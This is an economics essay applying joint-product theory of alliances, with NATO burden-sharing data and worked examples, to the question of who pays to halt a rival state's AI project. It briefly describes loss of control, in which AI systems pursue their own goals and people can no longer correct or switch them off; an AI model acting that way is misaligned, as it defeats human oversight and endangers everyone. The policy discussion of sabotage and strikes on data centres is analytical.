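# Joint-product theory and the private gains from stopping a rival AI project

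## Why stopping a dangerous AI project looks like a public good

The leading AI companies say they want to build systems more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, might follow soon afterwards. A government that sees a rival state getting close to superintelligence may decide that the rival's project is too dangerous to continue and try to stop it. Stopping the project is expensive and sometimes risky, but if it really was dangerous, every other country becomes safer too. This raises the questions of who pays to stop a dangerous AI project, and whether it matters if the payer profits, for example because its own AI companies lose their strongest competitor.

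Todd Sandler, James Murdoch and Richard Cornes developed joint-product theory to study military alliances, where one country's army also protects its neighbours. The theory deals with activities that yield some benefits for everybody and others for the provider alone. In the AI case, the provider is the enforcer, the state that acts to halt or slow another state's project. The target is the state whose project the enforcer halts or slows, and a bystander is any other state affected.

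The theory starts from the idea of a public good, which is a good that is both nonrival and nonexcludable. A streetlamp is an example. Its light is nonrival because one pedestrian's use of it leaves just as much for the next. It is nonexcludable because the householder who paid for the lamp has no practical way to keep the light from the neighbours. The neighbours may notice that they get the light whether or not they contribute, and free-ride by giving less than their share or nothing. If the whole street reasons this way, it may stay dark, even though everyone living there would gladly have paid a share.

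A good can be non-rival but excludable, or rival but non-excludable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a satellite network as an example of the first, since many can use it at once but its owner can close it to outsiders, and ocean fish stocks as an example of the second. A lead in AI, meaning how far one state's best systems are ahead of a rival's, is excludable, but safety from a catastrophe that would have hit everybody is not.

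### Means and dangers

The mildest way to stop a project is to negotiate limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the training of any AI system with more than 10^24 computing operations, and would track the specialised chips that such training needs. Their draft also has teeth: export controls on chips and on the inputs for making them, sanctions, visa bans and, if need be, disruption of the offending project. (They concede that the deal would give up the American lead.)

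Without a treaty, states could still hold back one another's AI progress by threatening to sabotage it. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe such a world in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and note that it stays stable only while outsiders can see into the projects and reach them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and preventive war. They are unsure that cyberattacks would work, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, though less hard if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. All these means impose losses or risks on the enforcer, from its chip makers' lost sales to the risk of nuclear war.

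Enforcement addresses two dangers, which affect states differently. One is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival. Its likelihood is disputed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at the top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at all tasks.

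The other danger is domination by the winner. In this case, the AI obeys its owners, who want to dictate to everyone else. Roussel and colleagues express the size of the prize for winning as a number between 0, where coming first brings no special advantage, and 1, where the winner takes all and the loser may end up subordinate. A close ally of the winner might live comfortably with that outcome, but the winner's main rival would not.

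Protection from loss of control meets both tests for a public good about as clearly as any good does. If a project would have ended in disaster for the whole world, stopping it protects Paraguay as surely as it protects the enforcer, and Paraguay's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. Protection from domination is a less clear case. No one can easily exclude a bystander from it, but states will value it very differently, and a bystander that expects the enforcer to dominate instead of the target may not value it at all.

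### Safety as a global public good

People have described AI safety as a public good for about a decade. AI Impacts (2016) borrowed a classification from Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, which sorts global public goods by whose effort counts. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort by one country or coalition. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest effort anywhere, slowing climate change depends on the total effort, and keeping nuclear weapons unused depends on everybody's restraint. AI Impacts put the technical problem of controlling superintelligence in the same class as deflecting an asteroid. It put refraining from seizing superintelligence's benefits for one's own country in the class that requires mutual restraint, where goods are much harder to supply.

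*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) reviewed the existing writing on the subject. Two years later, a philosopher of technology applied the free-rider problem to the open letter that had asked AI developers for a six-month pause, and pointed out that nothing existed to enforce one (*AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, Clemson News). The term "public good" then entered diplomacy. Blomquist and colleagues collect examples, including a Chinese report launched at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 and a declaration from Venice that September, in which Chinese and Western scientists found it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good".

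Most of this literature is about safety research, shared standards and voluntary restraint, rather than stopping someone else's project. Where stopping a project fits in Barrett's scheme depends on how many projects there are to stop. If only one is close to becoming dangerous, a single best effort by one capable state is enough. Barrett lists a similar case, suppressing an epidemic at its source, and AI Impacts observed that goods of this kind tend to get supplied because some country usually finds it worthwhile. But a lasting halt takes more than one act. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Enforcement then has to continue against one project after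 another, and its success depends on the total effort.

A state deciding how much to spend on enforcement counts the safety it gains for itself, but not the safety it provides to the other 190 or so countries. Each of those countries makes the same calculation, which is the basis for the pessimistic answer to the question of who will pay. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI, but would like to keep their own development advantages. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar problem among developers, who wish, or claim to wish, to slow down but cannot because the others would overtake them.

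Free-riding may be an even worse problem for AI than for defence. Before anyone signs a treaty, the leader of an alliance can at least hint that it will not defend a country that contributes nothing. An enforcer cannot make that threat about loss of control, because it cannot protect itself without also protecting the free-rider. When enforcement works, the catastrophe does not happen, so the free-rider can also sincerely claim that it never would have.

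### Olson and Zeckhauser's argument

The classic statement of the problem is Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They wanted to explain complaints that the United States carried more than its share of NATO's burden and that the alliance never raised as many divisions as its members had declared necessary. They thought national interest could explain both problems, which some observers attributed to American virtue and other members' lack of responsibility.

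Military forces that deter an attack on one ally generally deter attacks on the others too, and they can protect an additional ally at little extra cost. Deterrence is therefore a public good, with states rather than citizens as the public.

An ally setting its budget weighs defence against everything else the money could buy, and stops when the last unit of defence is worth to it what that unit costs. If the other allies then spend more, the country gets extra defence for free. This has the same effect as a rise in its income, and it will normally want to spend part of that rise on other things, so it cuts its own forces. Its reaction curve, which shows how much it contributes for each amount that the others contribute, therefore slopes downwards. Where two allies' curves cross, neither has any reason to change its contribution.

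Two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, illustrate how size matters in an alliance. Big Atlantis places the higher absolute value on defence, so it would buy more on its own. If both kept up their old spending after forming an alliance, they would together have more defence than even Big Atlantis thinks worth the price. Big Atlantis therefore cuts back until the total falls to what it would have bought alone. That total is still more than Little Atlantis would have paid for, so Little Atlantis buys nothing.

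This result leaves out income effects, which are changes in a country's demand for more defence depending on what it has already given up. Including them makes the imbalance smaller but does not remove it. Suppose Big Atlantis is twice the size of Little Atlantis, with the same tastes and income per head, and carries exactly twice the burden. One more unit of defence is then worth twice as much to Big Atlantis but costs both countries the same. Either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less, so the burden will not stay proportional to size.

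The allies also buy too little in total. Each ally stops buying when another unit is worth only as much to it as the unit costs. The best amount for the alliance is the point where another unit's combined value to all the allies equals its cost, and this amount is larger whenever the other allies would still have some use for more.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory by comparing the size of NATO's members in 1964 with the share of national product each spent on defence.

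| Country | Gross national product, 1964 (billion US dollars) | Defence budget (% of GNP) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.03 | 9.0 |
| Germany | 88.87 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 79.46 | 7.0 |
| France | 73.40 | 6.7 |
| Italy | 43.63 | 4.1 |
| Canada | 38.14 | 4.4 |
| Netherlands | 15.00 | 4.9 |
| Belgium | 13.43 | 3.7 |
| Denmark | 7.73 | 3.3 |
| Turkey | 6.69 | 5.8 |
| Norway | 5.64 | 3.9 |
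| Greece | 4.31 | 4.2 |
| Portugal | 2.88 | 7.7 |
| Luxembourg | 0.53 | 1.7 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.49, where 1 would mean that size and effort put the countries in exactly the same order. The correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the figure for 1960 was 0.635. This is respectable support for the theory, but the sample is only fourteen countries and the result depends on a few of them. Recalculating from the table without the United States lowers the coefficient to about 0.36, while leaving out Portugal instead raises it to about 0.73. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so its army served a private purpose, and Olson and Zeckhauser noted that such private benefits make the whole problem less severe. Harrison (2019), in *The Cold War*, a set of lecture slides on burden-sharing, summarizes the theory's prediction as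 "the small will exploit the large" and treats Portugal as an exception that supports the rule.

A better piece of evidence, to my mind's eye less exposed to a single country, comes from NATO's shared pipelines and depots.

Members negotiate fixed percentages for the shared facilities in advance, so each pays only a fraction of any additional unit. If free-riding explains the table above, the pattern should change here. It does. Olson and Zeckhauser found that the larger members devoted a smaller percentage of national income to the shared facilities, with a rank correlation of −0.538. Some of this has another cause, since the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries.

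### A numerical example

A numerical example can illustrate the same logic for AI, though its figures don't measure any real state. Olson and Zeckhauser built their model for alliances and international organisations, and the step from armies to AI enforcement is derived from that model.

Three states want a fourth state's project stopped. Let $Q$ be the total enforcement they supply together, in units that cost 1 each. State $i$ values the resulting safety at $a_i \ln Q$, where $a_i$ measures how much the state cares. A state may care more because it is large, believes the warnings or has the most to fear from the target. The logarithm makes each further unit worth less than the one before. Let $a_1 = 6$ and $a_2 = a_3 = 3$.

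One more unit is worth $a_i/Q$ to state $i$ (the derivative of $a_i \ln Q$). The state keeps buying until this value falls to the unit cost of 1, which happens at $Q = a_i$. Acting alone, State 1 would buy 6 units, and either of the others would buy 3. A state's reaction curve shows how much it buys when others contribute: enough to bring the total up to its own $a_i$, or nothing if the others' total is already that high.

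If State 1 supplies 6, a further unit is worth 3/6 = 0.5 to State 2 or State 3 and costs 1, so neither buys any. State 1 gets no help and has no reason to move from 6. No other outcome is stable. If State 2 or State 3 were buying any units, the total would have to be 3, because they stop buying at that point. But at 3 a further unit is worth 6/3 = 2 to State 1, so State 1 would buy more.

A further unit is worth (6 + 3 + 3)/$Q$ = 12/$Q$ to the three states together. This equals the cost of 1 at $Q$ = 12, which is the best amount for them jointly. When each state decides separately, they supply half that amount, and one state pays for all of it. The next table shows each state's net benefit, the value of its safety minus what it pays.

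| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone: $Q$ = 6, State 1 pays 6 | 4.75 | 5.38 | 5.38 | 15.50 |
| Joint optimum: $Q$ = 12, the states pay 6, 3 and 3 | 8.91 | 4.45 | 4.45 | 17.82 |

In the first row, the free-riders do better than the enforcer, although they care only half as much about safety. In the second row, State 1 pays half the cost of every unit and the others pay a quarter each, a fixed split like the one NATO uses for its pipelines. All three states then want 12 units, because at $Q$ = 12, 6/$Q$ equals State 1's share of 0.5 and 3/$Q$ equals the others' share of 0.25. Yet States 2 and 3 were better off when State 1 paid for everything. They would gain from an agreement on 12 units only if they each paid less than about 2.08, and State 1 would gain only if they each paid more than about 0.92. A payment between those figures would benefit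 all three, but States 2 and 3 would each prefer that the other one sign the agreement. These sums leave out the target's losses, so 12 units is the best amount for the three states but not necessarily for the world.

Some enforcement, such as a strike on a data centre, either happens or does not. For such cases Harrison offers a simpler game, in which two states face one job that is worth B to each of them and costs C. Suppose B is 10. If C is 14, neither state will act alone because it would lose 4, even though each would gain 3 if they split the cost equally. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the job stays undone. If C is 6, each state would rather do the job itself than leave it undone, but would prefer that the other do it.

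The second case is the main reason for doubting the pessimists. If a project threatened human extinction, stopping it would be worth almost any sacrifice to a great power, however little the bystanders contributed. Blomquist and colleagues similarly suggest that great powers might form a "privileged group", Olson's term for actors with enough at stake to supply a public good regardless of what others do. Olson and Zeckhauser also allowed for emergencies such as all-out war, in which a country may keep up its own defence effort even as its allies increase theirs, as Britain did between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew.

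But both escapes work only if the government is convinced of the danger, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A state that gives the catastrophe a small probability has a small $a_i$, and if the target has nuclear weapons, C is enormous. The free-riding argument is therefore strongest when the warning is early and disputed and the target can retaliate.

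A second position is that a private gain, such as a larger lead in AI, can give the enforcer reason to provide safety that it would otherwise leave to others. A third is that the same gain gives the target and bystanders reason to see the enforcement as a bid for monopoly.

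## The joint-product model of shared defence

An army has joint products, as does a lamp over a front door. The lamp's are light on the pavement, which benefits the whole street, and light on the keyhole, which benefits only the household. If the neighbours put up their own lamps, the pavement will be lit anyway, but the keyhole will stay dark unless the household buys a lamp too.

Olson and Zeckhauser mentioned private benefits only as a qualification to their theory of alliances, but later economists built them into the theory. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, credit van Ypersele de Strihou (1967) and Sandler (1977) with the idea that military spending has several outputs, some more public than others. Sandler and Cauley (1975), in *On the Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that some defence spending buys an impure public good,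 one that is partly rival or partly excludable, and Sandler (1977) developed the argument in *Impurity of Defense*. Runje and Kotarski (2026) write in *Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future* that this work shifted attention from the American nuclear umbrella to conventional troops, who cannot defend two places at once, and to benefits that only one nation enjoys.

Murdoch and Sandler (1982), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of NATO*, found that how an ally responds when another spends more depends on how the ally's demand for defence grows with its income, and on whether the outputs of defence are complements or substitutes. (Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other worth more, and substitutes if it makes the other worth less.) Cornes and Sandler (1984) provided the general mathematics in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*. Their model covers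 any purchase with a public and a private output, including gifts to charity. Olson and Zeckhauser's alliance is the special case in which the private output is zero.

### Deterrence, damage limitation and ally-specific benefits

Deterrence, the benefit that Olson and Zeckhauser had in mind, is the most public output of defence. An ally is hard to exclude from it because an attack on the ally may also harm the state that owns the nuclear missiles, by killing that state's soldiers or spreading fallout. The owner will then probably retaliate whether or not the ally has paid its share. During the Cold War, American troops and their families in West Germany, Britain and Italy served as a tripwire. Sandler and Murdoch think this is why Europeans at first opposed the American withdrawals after the Cold War, despite having complained about hosting the troops.

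Damage limitation means protection once deterrence has failed. It is partly public, because troops along a frontier shield all the countries behind it. But a given army is spread more thinly as the frontier gets longer, which Sandler and Murdoch call force thinning. The country that supplies the troops also decides where to station them, so it can exclude an ally from their protection.

Geography can also lower the cost of defence for allies. Sandler and Murdoch imagine three square countries in a row, where guarding each side costs 1. Separately, the countries guard twelve sides. As allies, they can leave the borders between them unguarded and guard only eight, which saves 4. The middle country can bargain for a large part of the saving, because the other two share no border and would save nothing without it.

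The third output consists of ally-specific benefits, which help only the provider. Sandler and Murdoch's examples include the British campaign against terrorism in Northern Ireland, the Greek and Turkish forces protecting their respective parts of Cyprus, and the British forces in the Falkland Islands, 12,000 km from Britain. Britain expelled Argentine troops from the Falklands in 1982, and American or German spending on the defence of Europe would not have recovered the islands for it. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, add disaster relief at home.

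Most weapons yield a mixture of public and private benefits. Strategic nuclear missiles can't put down an insurgency or bring food to a flooded town, so their benefits are mainly public, although the state that controls them may win some concessions from its allies. Conventional forces can do such local jobs, limit damage in a war and help to deter one.

### What an ally buys

Cornes and Sandler reduce this to one private output and one public output. An ally buys $q$ units of military activity at a price of $p$ each and spends the rest of its income on other things. Each unit yields $\beta$ units of a private output $x$ and $\gamma$ units of a public output $z$. The ally gets all of its own $x$ and none of the other allies'. It also benefits from $Z$, the allies' total public output.

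The ally keeps buying until

$$p = \beta \cdot MRS_x + \gamma \cdot MRS_z .$$

$MRS$ stands for marginal rate of substitution. $MRS_x$ is the largest amount of other spending that the ally would give up for one more unit of the private output, and $MRS_z$ is the same for the public output. The right-hand side is therefore the most the ally would pay for the private and public outputs that one more unit of activity produces.

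Suppose that a unit of defence costs 10 and yields one unit of each output, and that an ally would pay 6 for the private part and 4 for the public part. The ally is just willing to buy the unit, which it would not be without the private part. If four other allies would also pay 4 each for the public part, the unit is worth 6 + 5 × 4 = 26 to the alliance. The private benefit leads the ally to buy more, but the ally still stops when another unit would be worth less than 10 to it, regardless of what that unit would be worth to the others.

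### How an ally responds when others spend more

As in Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, when one ally spends more, another unit of the public output is worth less to the other ally, which therefore has a reason to spend less. The same increase can raise or lower the value of the private output to that other ally.

Cornes and Sandler borrow a test from the economist John Hicks. The ally receives more $Z$ while its $x$ stays fixed, and loses enough of its other spending to be no better off than before. The two outputs are complements if the ally would now pay more for another unit of $x$, and substitutes if it would pay less. The householder's lamp and the street lighting could be either. Good street lighting may tempt the householder to go out in the evening and so need the light on the keyhole more often, or it may reach the keyhole and make the lamp pointless.

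The slope of the reaction curve follows from the buying rule. The two marginal rates of substitution are $\pi_x$ and $\pi_Z$, and a second subscript shows which output's increase changes them. For example, $\pi_{ZZ}$ is how much one more unit of the public output changes willingness to pay for that output, and $\pi_{xZ}$ is how much the same unit changes willingness to pay for the private output. Both $\pi_{xx}$ and $\pi_{ZZ}$ are normally negative, while $\pi_{xZ}$ is positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

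Let the second ally buy a little more, $dq_2$, each unit of which yields $\gamma_2$ units of the public output. The first ally adjusts its own purchases by $dq_1$. The price has not changed, so the value of the bundle must end up where it started. With the ally's utility, or overall satisfaction, held constant, this means

$$0 = (\beta^2\pi_{xx} + 2\beta\gamma\pi_{xZ} + \gamma^2\pi_{ZZ})\,dq_1 + \gamma_2(\beta\pi_{xZ} + \gamma\pi_{ZZ})\,dq_2 .$$

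Solving for the response gives

$$\frac{dq_1}{dq_2} = \frac{\gamma_2(\beta\pi_{xZ} + \gamma\pi_{ZZ})}{D}, \qquad D = -(\beta^2\pi_{xx} + 2\beta\gamma\pi_{xZ} + \gamma^2\pi_{ZZ}).$$

$D$ measures how quickly further units lose value to the first ally as it buys more of them. Under Cornes and Sandler's assumptions about preferences, $D$ is always positive, so the sign of the slope depends on the numerator, which measures how an extra unit from the second ally changes the value of the first ally's next unit.

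If $\beta = 0$, there is no private output, and everything cancels except $-\gamma_2/\gamma$. This equals −1 when the two allies' units are equally productive. The first ally then cuts one unit for every unit the second adds, so total protection does not change. Economists call this a full offset.

With a private output, the numerator contains two terms. The first, $\gamma\pi_{ZZ}$, is negative and pulls the ally towards cutting back. If the outputs are complements, the second, $\beta\pi_{xZ}$, is positive and pulls the ally towards spending more. If this second term is larger in absolute size, the curve slopes upwards and the ally responds to more spending by spending more itself.

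The next table uses invented numbers in Cornes and Sandler's formula. Each unit of activity yields one unit of the public output and, except in the top row, one unit of the private output. Each extra unit of the private output lowers the ally's willingness to pay for another unit of that output by 2 ($\pi_{xx} = -2$). For the public output, the drop is 1 ($\pi_{ZZ} = -1$). The second ally buys 3 more units.

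| Relation between the outputs | $\pi_{xZ}$ | Change in the first ally's purchases |
|---|---|---|
| No private output | – | −3 |
| Substitutes | −1 | −1.2 |
| Unrelated | 0 | −1 |
| Complements | 1 | 0 |
| Stronger complements | 1.2 | +1 |

Most of the improvement doesn't require complementarity. Adding an unrelated private output shrinks the cut from 3 units to 1, because an ally that cuts its own forces also loses private benefits that the other ally's forces don't replace.

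An upward slope requires more, and some private benefits can't produce one. Cornes and Sandler assume that $\pi_{xx}\pi_{ZZ}$ is larger than $\pi_{xZ}^2$, which limits how complementary the outputs can be. Combining this with the condition for an upward slope gives $\beta^2|\pi_{xx}| > \gamma^2|\pi_{ZZ}|$. If a unit of activity yields equal amounts of both outputs, the marginal value of the private output must fall faster than that of the public one as the ally gets more of each. A private benefit whose marginal value hardly falls can keep an ally spending, but it can't make the ally spend more in response to others' efforts.

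So far we have held utility constant, which simplifies the algebra but is unlikely in practice. Free protection also has an income effect. The ally will probably want more of both outputs, which adds a second, usually positive, term to the slope. If this effect is strong enough, it can make the curve slope upwards even when the outputs aren't complements. But the curve can also slope upwards without an income effect, as Cornes and Sandler (1994) confirmed in *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model*, whereas with a pure public good only an income effect could make it do so.

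NATO's doctrine of flexible response is the standard example of complements. Until the 1960s, NATO threatened to answer a Soviet attack with an all-out nuclear strike, so an American missile could substitute for many European tanks. Under the doctrine it adopted in 1967, NATO would respond in measured steps, and it expected the early stages of a war to be conventional, so missiles and tanks had to work together. An ally that neglected its conventional forces became a weak point and might even attract an attack. In a 1984 paper on complementarity and free-riding in NATO, Murdoch and Sandler predicted that the new doctrine would make the allies' reaction curves slope upwards, or at least less steeply downwards.

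If both allies' curves slope upwards, each increase prompts another. Cornes and Sandler show that this process settles down only if the product of the two slopes is less than 1. In the last row of the table, the slope is 1/3. If both allies have this slope and one decides to buy an extra unit, the other adds 1/3, the first adds another 1/9, and so on, until total purchases have risen by 1.5 units. With slopes above 1, each increase would be larger than the one before.

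An arms race has upward-sloping curves too. Harrison therefore classifies countries as rivals if their military budgets rise together, whatever their leaders say, and as allies if they cut back when the other spends more. But flexible response could also make loyal allies' budgets rise together, so an upward slope does not distinguish allies from rivals without other information about why the second country is spending.

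### Easy riding and the size of the group

Cornes and Sandler prefer the term "easy rider" to "free rider", because a free ride implies contributing nothing, while most members of a group contribute something but less than they should. To measure the shortfall, they divide the amount the members supply when each decides alone by the amount that would be best for them jointly. The index is 1 if there is no easy riding and falls towards 0 as easy riding increases. In the earlier example of three states that supplied 6 units when 12 would have been best, it is 0.5.

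Cornes and Sandler warn against reading the index as a measure of welfare. Those three states had half the ideal quantity but about 87% of the possible net benefit (15.50 out of 17.82), because the first units were worth the most.

Economists had generally followed Olson in thinking that larger groups suffer more easy riding. To see how a private output changes this, take $n$ identical allies, each of which values the public output at $3 \ln Z$ and its own private output at $2 \ln x$. A unit of activity costs 1 and yields one unit of each output. These functions keep the arithmetic easy but leave out complementarity and income effects.

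When every ally buys $q$ units, the total is $Z = nq$. One more unit is worth $3/(nq) + 2/q$ to the ally that buys it, so each ally buys until this equals the cost of 1, at $q = 2 + 3/n$. The same unit is worth $3n/(nq) + 2/q = 5/q$ to the whole alliance, so the best amount is 5 units each. The index is $(2 + 3/n)/5$. Without the private output, each ally would buy $3/n$ units when 3 would be best, and the index would be $1/n$.

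| Number of allies | Index with no private output | Index with a private output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Very many | close to 0 | close to 0.40 |

In the middle column, the alliance buys 3 units in total however many members it has. In the right-hand column, easy riding still gets worse as the alliance grows, but the share of the best amount supplied doesn't fall below 0.40, because each ally keeps buying at least 2 units for its own purposes. The private part of the marginal benefit at the best amount is also 0.40 (2 out of 5). With these functions, then, a very large alliance in which 40% of the benefit from another unit is private supplies about 40% of what it should.

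Complementarity can reverse the trend. Cornes and Sandler draw a case in which the index rises as a group grows from two members to four. For a numerical example, suppose each ally is willing to pay $1 - 2x + 1.05Z$ for the next unit of the private output and $4 - Z + 1.05x$ for the next unit of the public output, with a price of 4. Each ally then buys 1.18 units in an alliance of two, 1.25 in an alliance of three and 1.33 in an alliance of four. The best amounts per ally are 2.78, 1.91 and 1.35, so the index rises from 0.42 to 0.65 to 0.98.

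The good result comes more from the allies' modest needs than from their generosity. Each ally buys only 13% more, while the best amount per ally falls by half, because four allies together produce almost as much of the public output as any of them could use. Cornes and Sandler treat this as an important case in its own right, since little under-supply is possible if people eventually have enough of a public good. They conclude that, in general, a larger group may make easy riding either worse or better when there are joint products.

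They also found that identical allies can contribute unequally. If reaction curves slope downwards steeply enough, two allies with the same income and tastes can settle into an arrangement where one provides most of the defence because it expects little from the other, which provides little because it expects a lot. Neither has a reason to change. An unequal burden is therefore weak evidence that the allies differ in wealth or in how much they value defence.

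### The excludable share

Sandler and Murdoch summarise the mixture of outputs in a single ratio, the excludable share, which is the fraction of an activity's total benefits that can be kept from others. For defence, they count both ally-specific benefits and damage limitation as excludable. The share depends on military doctrine, weapons technology, the threats allies perceive and who belongs to the alliance. For instance, a programme to curb the spread of nuclear weapons lowers the share because every country within range of such weapons benefits.

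They then compare an alliance whose defence is purely public with one in which the excludable share is high, and make five predictions.

| | Purely public defence | High excludable share |
|---|---|---|
| Size and burden | Large allies pay more than in proportion to their size | Every ally must pay for its own protection, so the disproportion shrinks |
| Total spending | Too low, because each ally counts only its own benefit | Closer to the best amount |
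| Membership | Any friendly country can join without reducing the others' protection | Force thinning limits membership, and allies with long exposed borders must contribute more troops |
| Organisation | Allies gain from giving up some control over their defence decisions | Loose links are enough |
| Benefits and burdens | Often a poor match | A better match |

The predictions about spending and about benefits and burdens rest on the same mechanism. Sandler and Shimizu explain that allies must reveal what they want in order to receive excludable benefits. A government can pretend not to care about deterrence and still get it, but if it pretends not to care about its own border, the border stays unguarded. Sandler and Murdoch add that excludable benefits can be bought and sold, or limited to members of a club that charges for admission.

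The prediction about organisation follows from the one about spending, because a central authority has little to correct if allies left to themselves already buy nearly the right amount. The prediction about membership differs from the others because it depends only on force thinning. If an alliance's excludable share were very high but made up entirely of jobs like guarding the Falklands, a new member would take nothing away from anyone.

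### A private benefit moves only the state that receives it

Private benefits motivate a provider because, as Sandler and Murdoch put it, an ally cannot get them from another ally's defence efforts. For the same reason, they do not motivate the other allies. In Cornes and Sandler's buying rule, an ally with no use for the private output has an $MRS_x$ of zero, so it behaves as if the output did not exist. British interests in the Falklands gave Britain, but not Norway, a reason to maintain a navy.

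This limit is easy to miss in calculations with identical allies, where everyone gets a private benefit at once. If two allies each value the public output at $3 \ln Z$, with units costing 1 as before, and neither receives a private benefit, they buy 3 units in total, which they might split equally. If one of them also receives a private output worth $2 \ln x$, it buys 5 units. Another unit is then worth only 3/5 = 0.6 to its partner, which therefore buys nothing.

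The alliance is better protected, with 5 units instead of 3. Its best amount has also risen, from 6 to 8, so the index of easy riding improves from 0.5 to about 0.63. But one ally now carries the whole burden, the opposite of what Sandler and Murdoch predict when the excludable share rises. If both allies had the private output, each would buy 3.5 units. Sandler and Murdoch's predictions about fair burdens therefore hold only if the private benefits are spread across the alliance. A private benefit to a single member can increase the total while making the sharing less fair.

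An alliance can try to spread private benefits among more of its members. *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia* (Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen, 2023) connects the joint-product model to what Olson called selective incentives, meaning rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member contributes. Some of these incentives come from geography, such as an exposed border, while others depend on what fellow members do. Small European countries that joined American-led operations in Afghanistan and Libya could earn prestige and a reputation as allies worth defending, and some may have feared that the United States would abandon them if they stayed away. Such incentives can reach an ally that would get no private benefit from the activity itself, but somebody has to provide the reward or make the threat believable.

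The model also assumes that one ally's private benefit does not harm another. In Cornes and Sandler's equations, an ally's satisfaction depends on its own private output and the public output, but not on its neighbour's private output. This is reasonable for the Falklands, since a British garrison in the South Atlantic does Belgium no harm. It is much less reasonable for Cyprus, Sandler and Murdoch's other example. Greek troops there may make Greece feel safer and Turkey less safe, and Turkish troops may do the reverse. Each government has a private reason to spend, so both budgets grow, but part of what each buys harms the other.

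## The case that a private gain pays for enforcement

An enforcer that stops or slows a rival's AI project gets several results at once, and it can keep some of them to itself. The next table sorts these results the way Sandler and Murdoch sorted the outputs of defence. They wrote about armies, so the application to AI is derived from their work and is not one of their findings.

| Result of enforcement | Who receives or bears it | Type |
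|---|---|---|
| Less risk that people lose control of AI | Every country, including the target | Public |
| Less risk that a hostile winner dominates other states | The enforcer, its allies and anyone else the winner would have threatened | Partly public |
| A larger share of the world market for AI | The enforcer's companies | Private |
| A military and intelligence edge | The enforcer, and allies it chooses to help | Mostly private |
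| Power to set the rules for AI | The enforcer and its coalition | Mostly private |
| Lost sales of chips and chipmaking tools | The enforcer's companies, and those of allies that join in | Private cost |
| Retaliation by the target | Mainly the enforcer | Private cost |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the reasoning behind the second row. Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state that builds a highly capable AI and keeps control of it threatens its rivals' survival, because the AI might invent weapons that cancel out their nuclear deterrents, for instance by revealing where every missile submarine is. It calls the result a "strategic monopoly" on power.

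Protection from a hostile winner is only partly public because the enforcer can withhold some of it. If the target's project fails outright, everyone is protected from it. But if the target continues a little way behind, an ally's safety will depend on having AI that finds weak points in its networks before the target's AI does, and the enforcer decides who gets such AI. As a small example, the American company Anthropic released its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. With access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China.

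The private costs can be large. Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that China imported more than $400 billion worth of semiconductors in 2024, more than any other good, including oil (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). AI chips are only part of that total, but American companies would like to sell them. Turkel, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, supports export controls but warns that they could weaken the industries they are meant to protect if they go too far. As for retaliation, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to an AI that matches people in every area.

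The gains and costs of enforcement go to different companies. When Washington bans a chip sale to a Chinese laboratory, the chip maker loses a customer and the American AI company gets a weaker competitor. As one would expect, Chhabra urged the senators to resist pressure to allow sales of more powerful chips. The model treats the state as one buyer that adds up all these gains and losses, but real governments do this imperfectly and under pressure from lobbyists.

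### Paying for caution out of a lead

People who worry about AI catastrophe often also want America to win. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness and an early statement of this view, contains the sentence "Every month of lead will matter for safety too." The reasoning is that two evenly matched rivals will each abandon caution for fear of the other, whereas a leader with time to spare can be careful.

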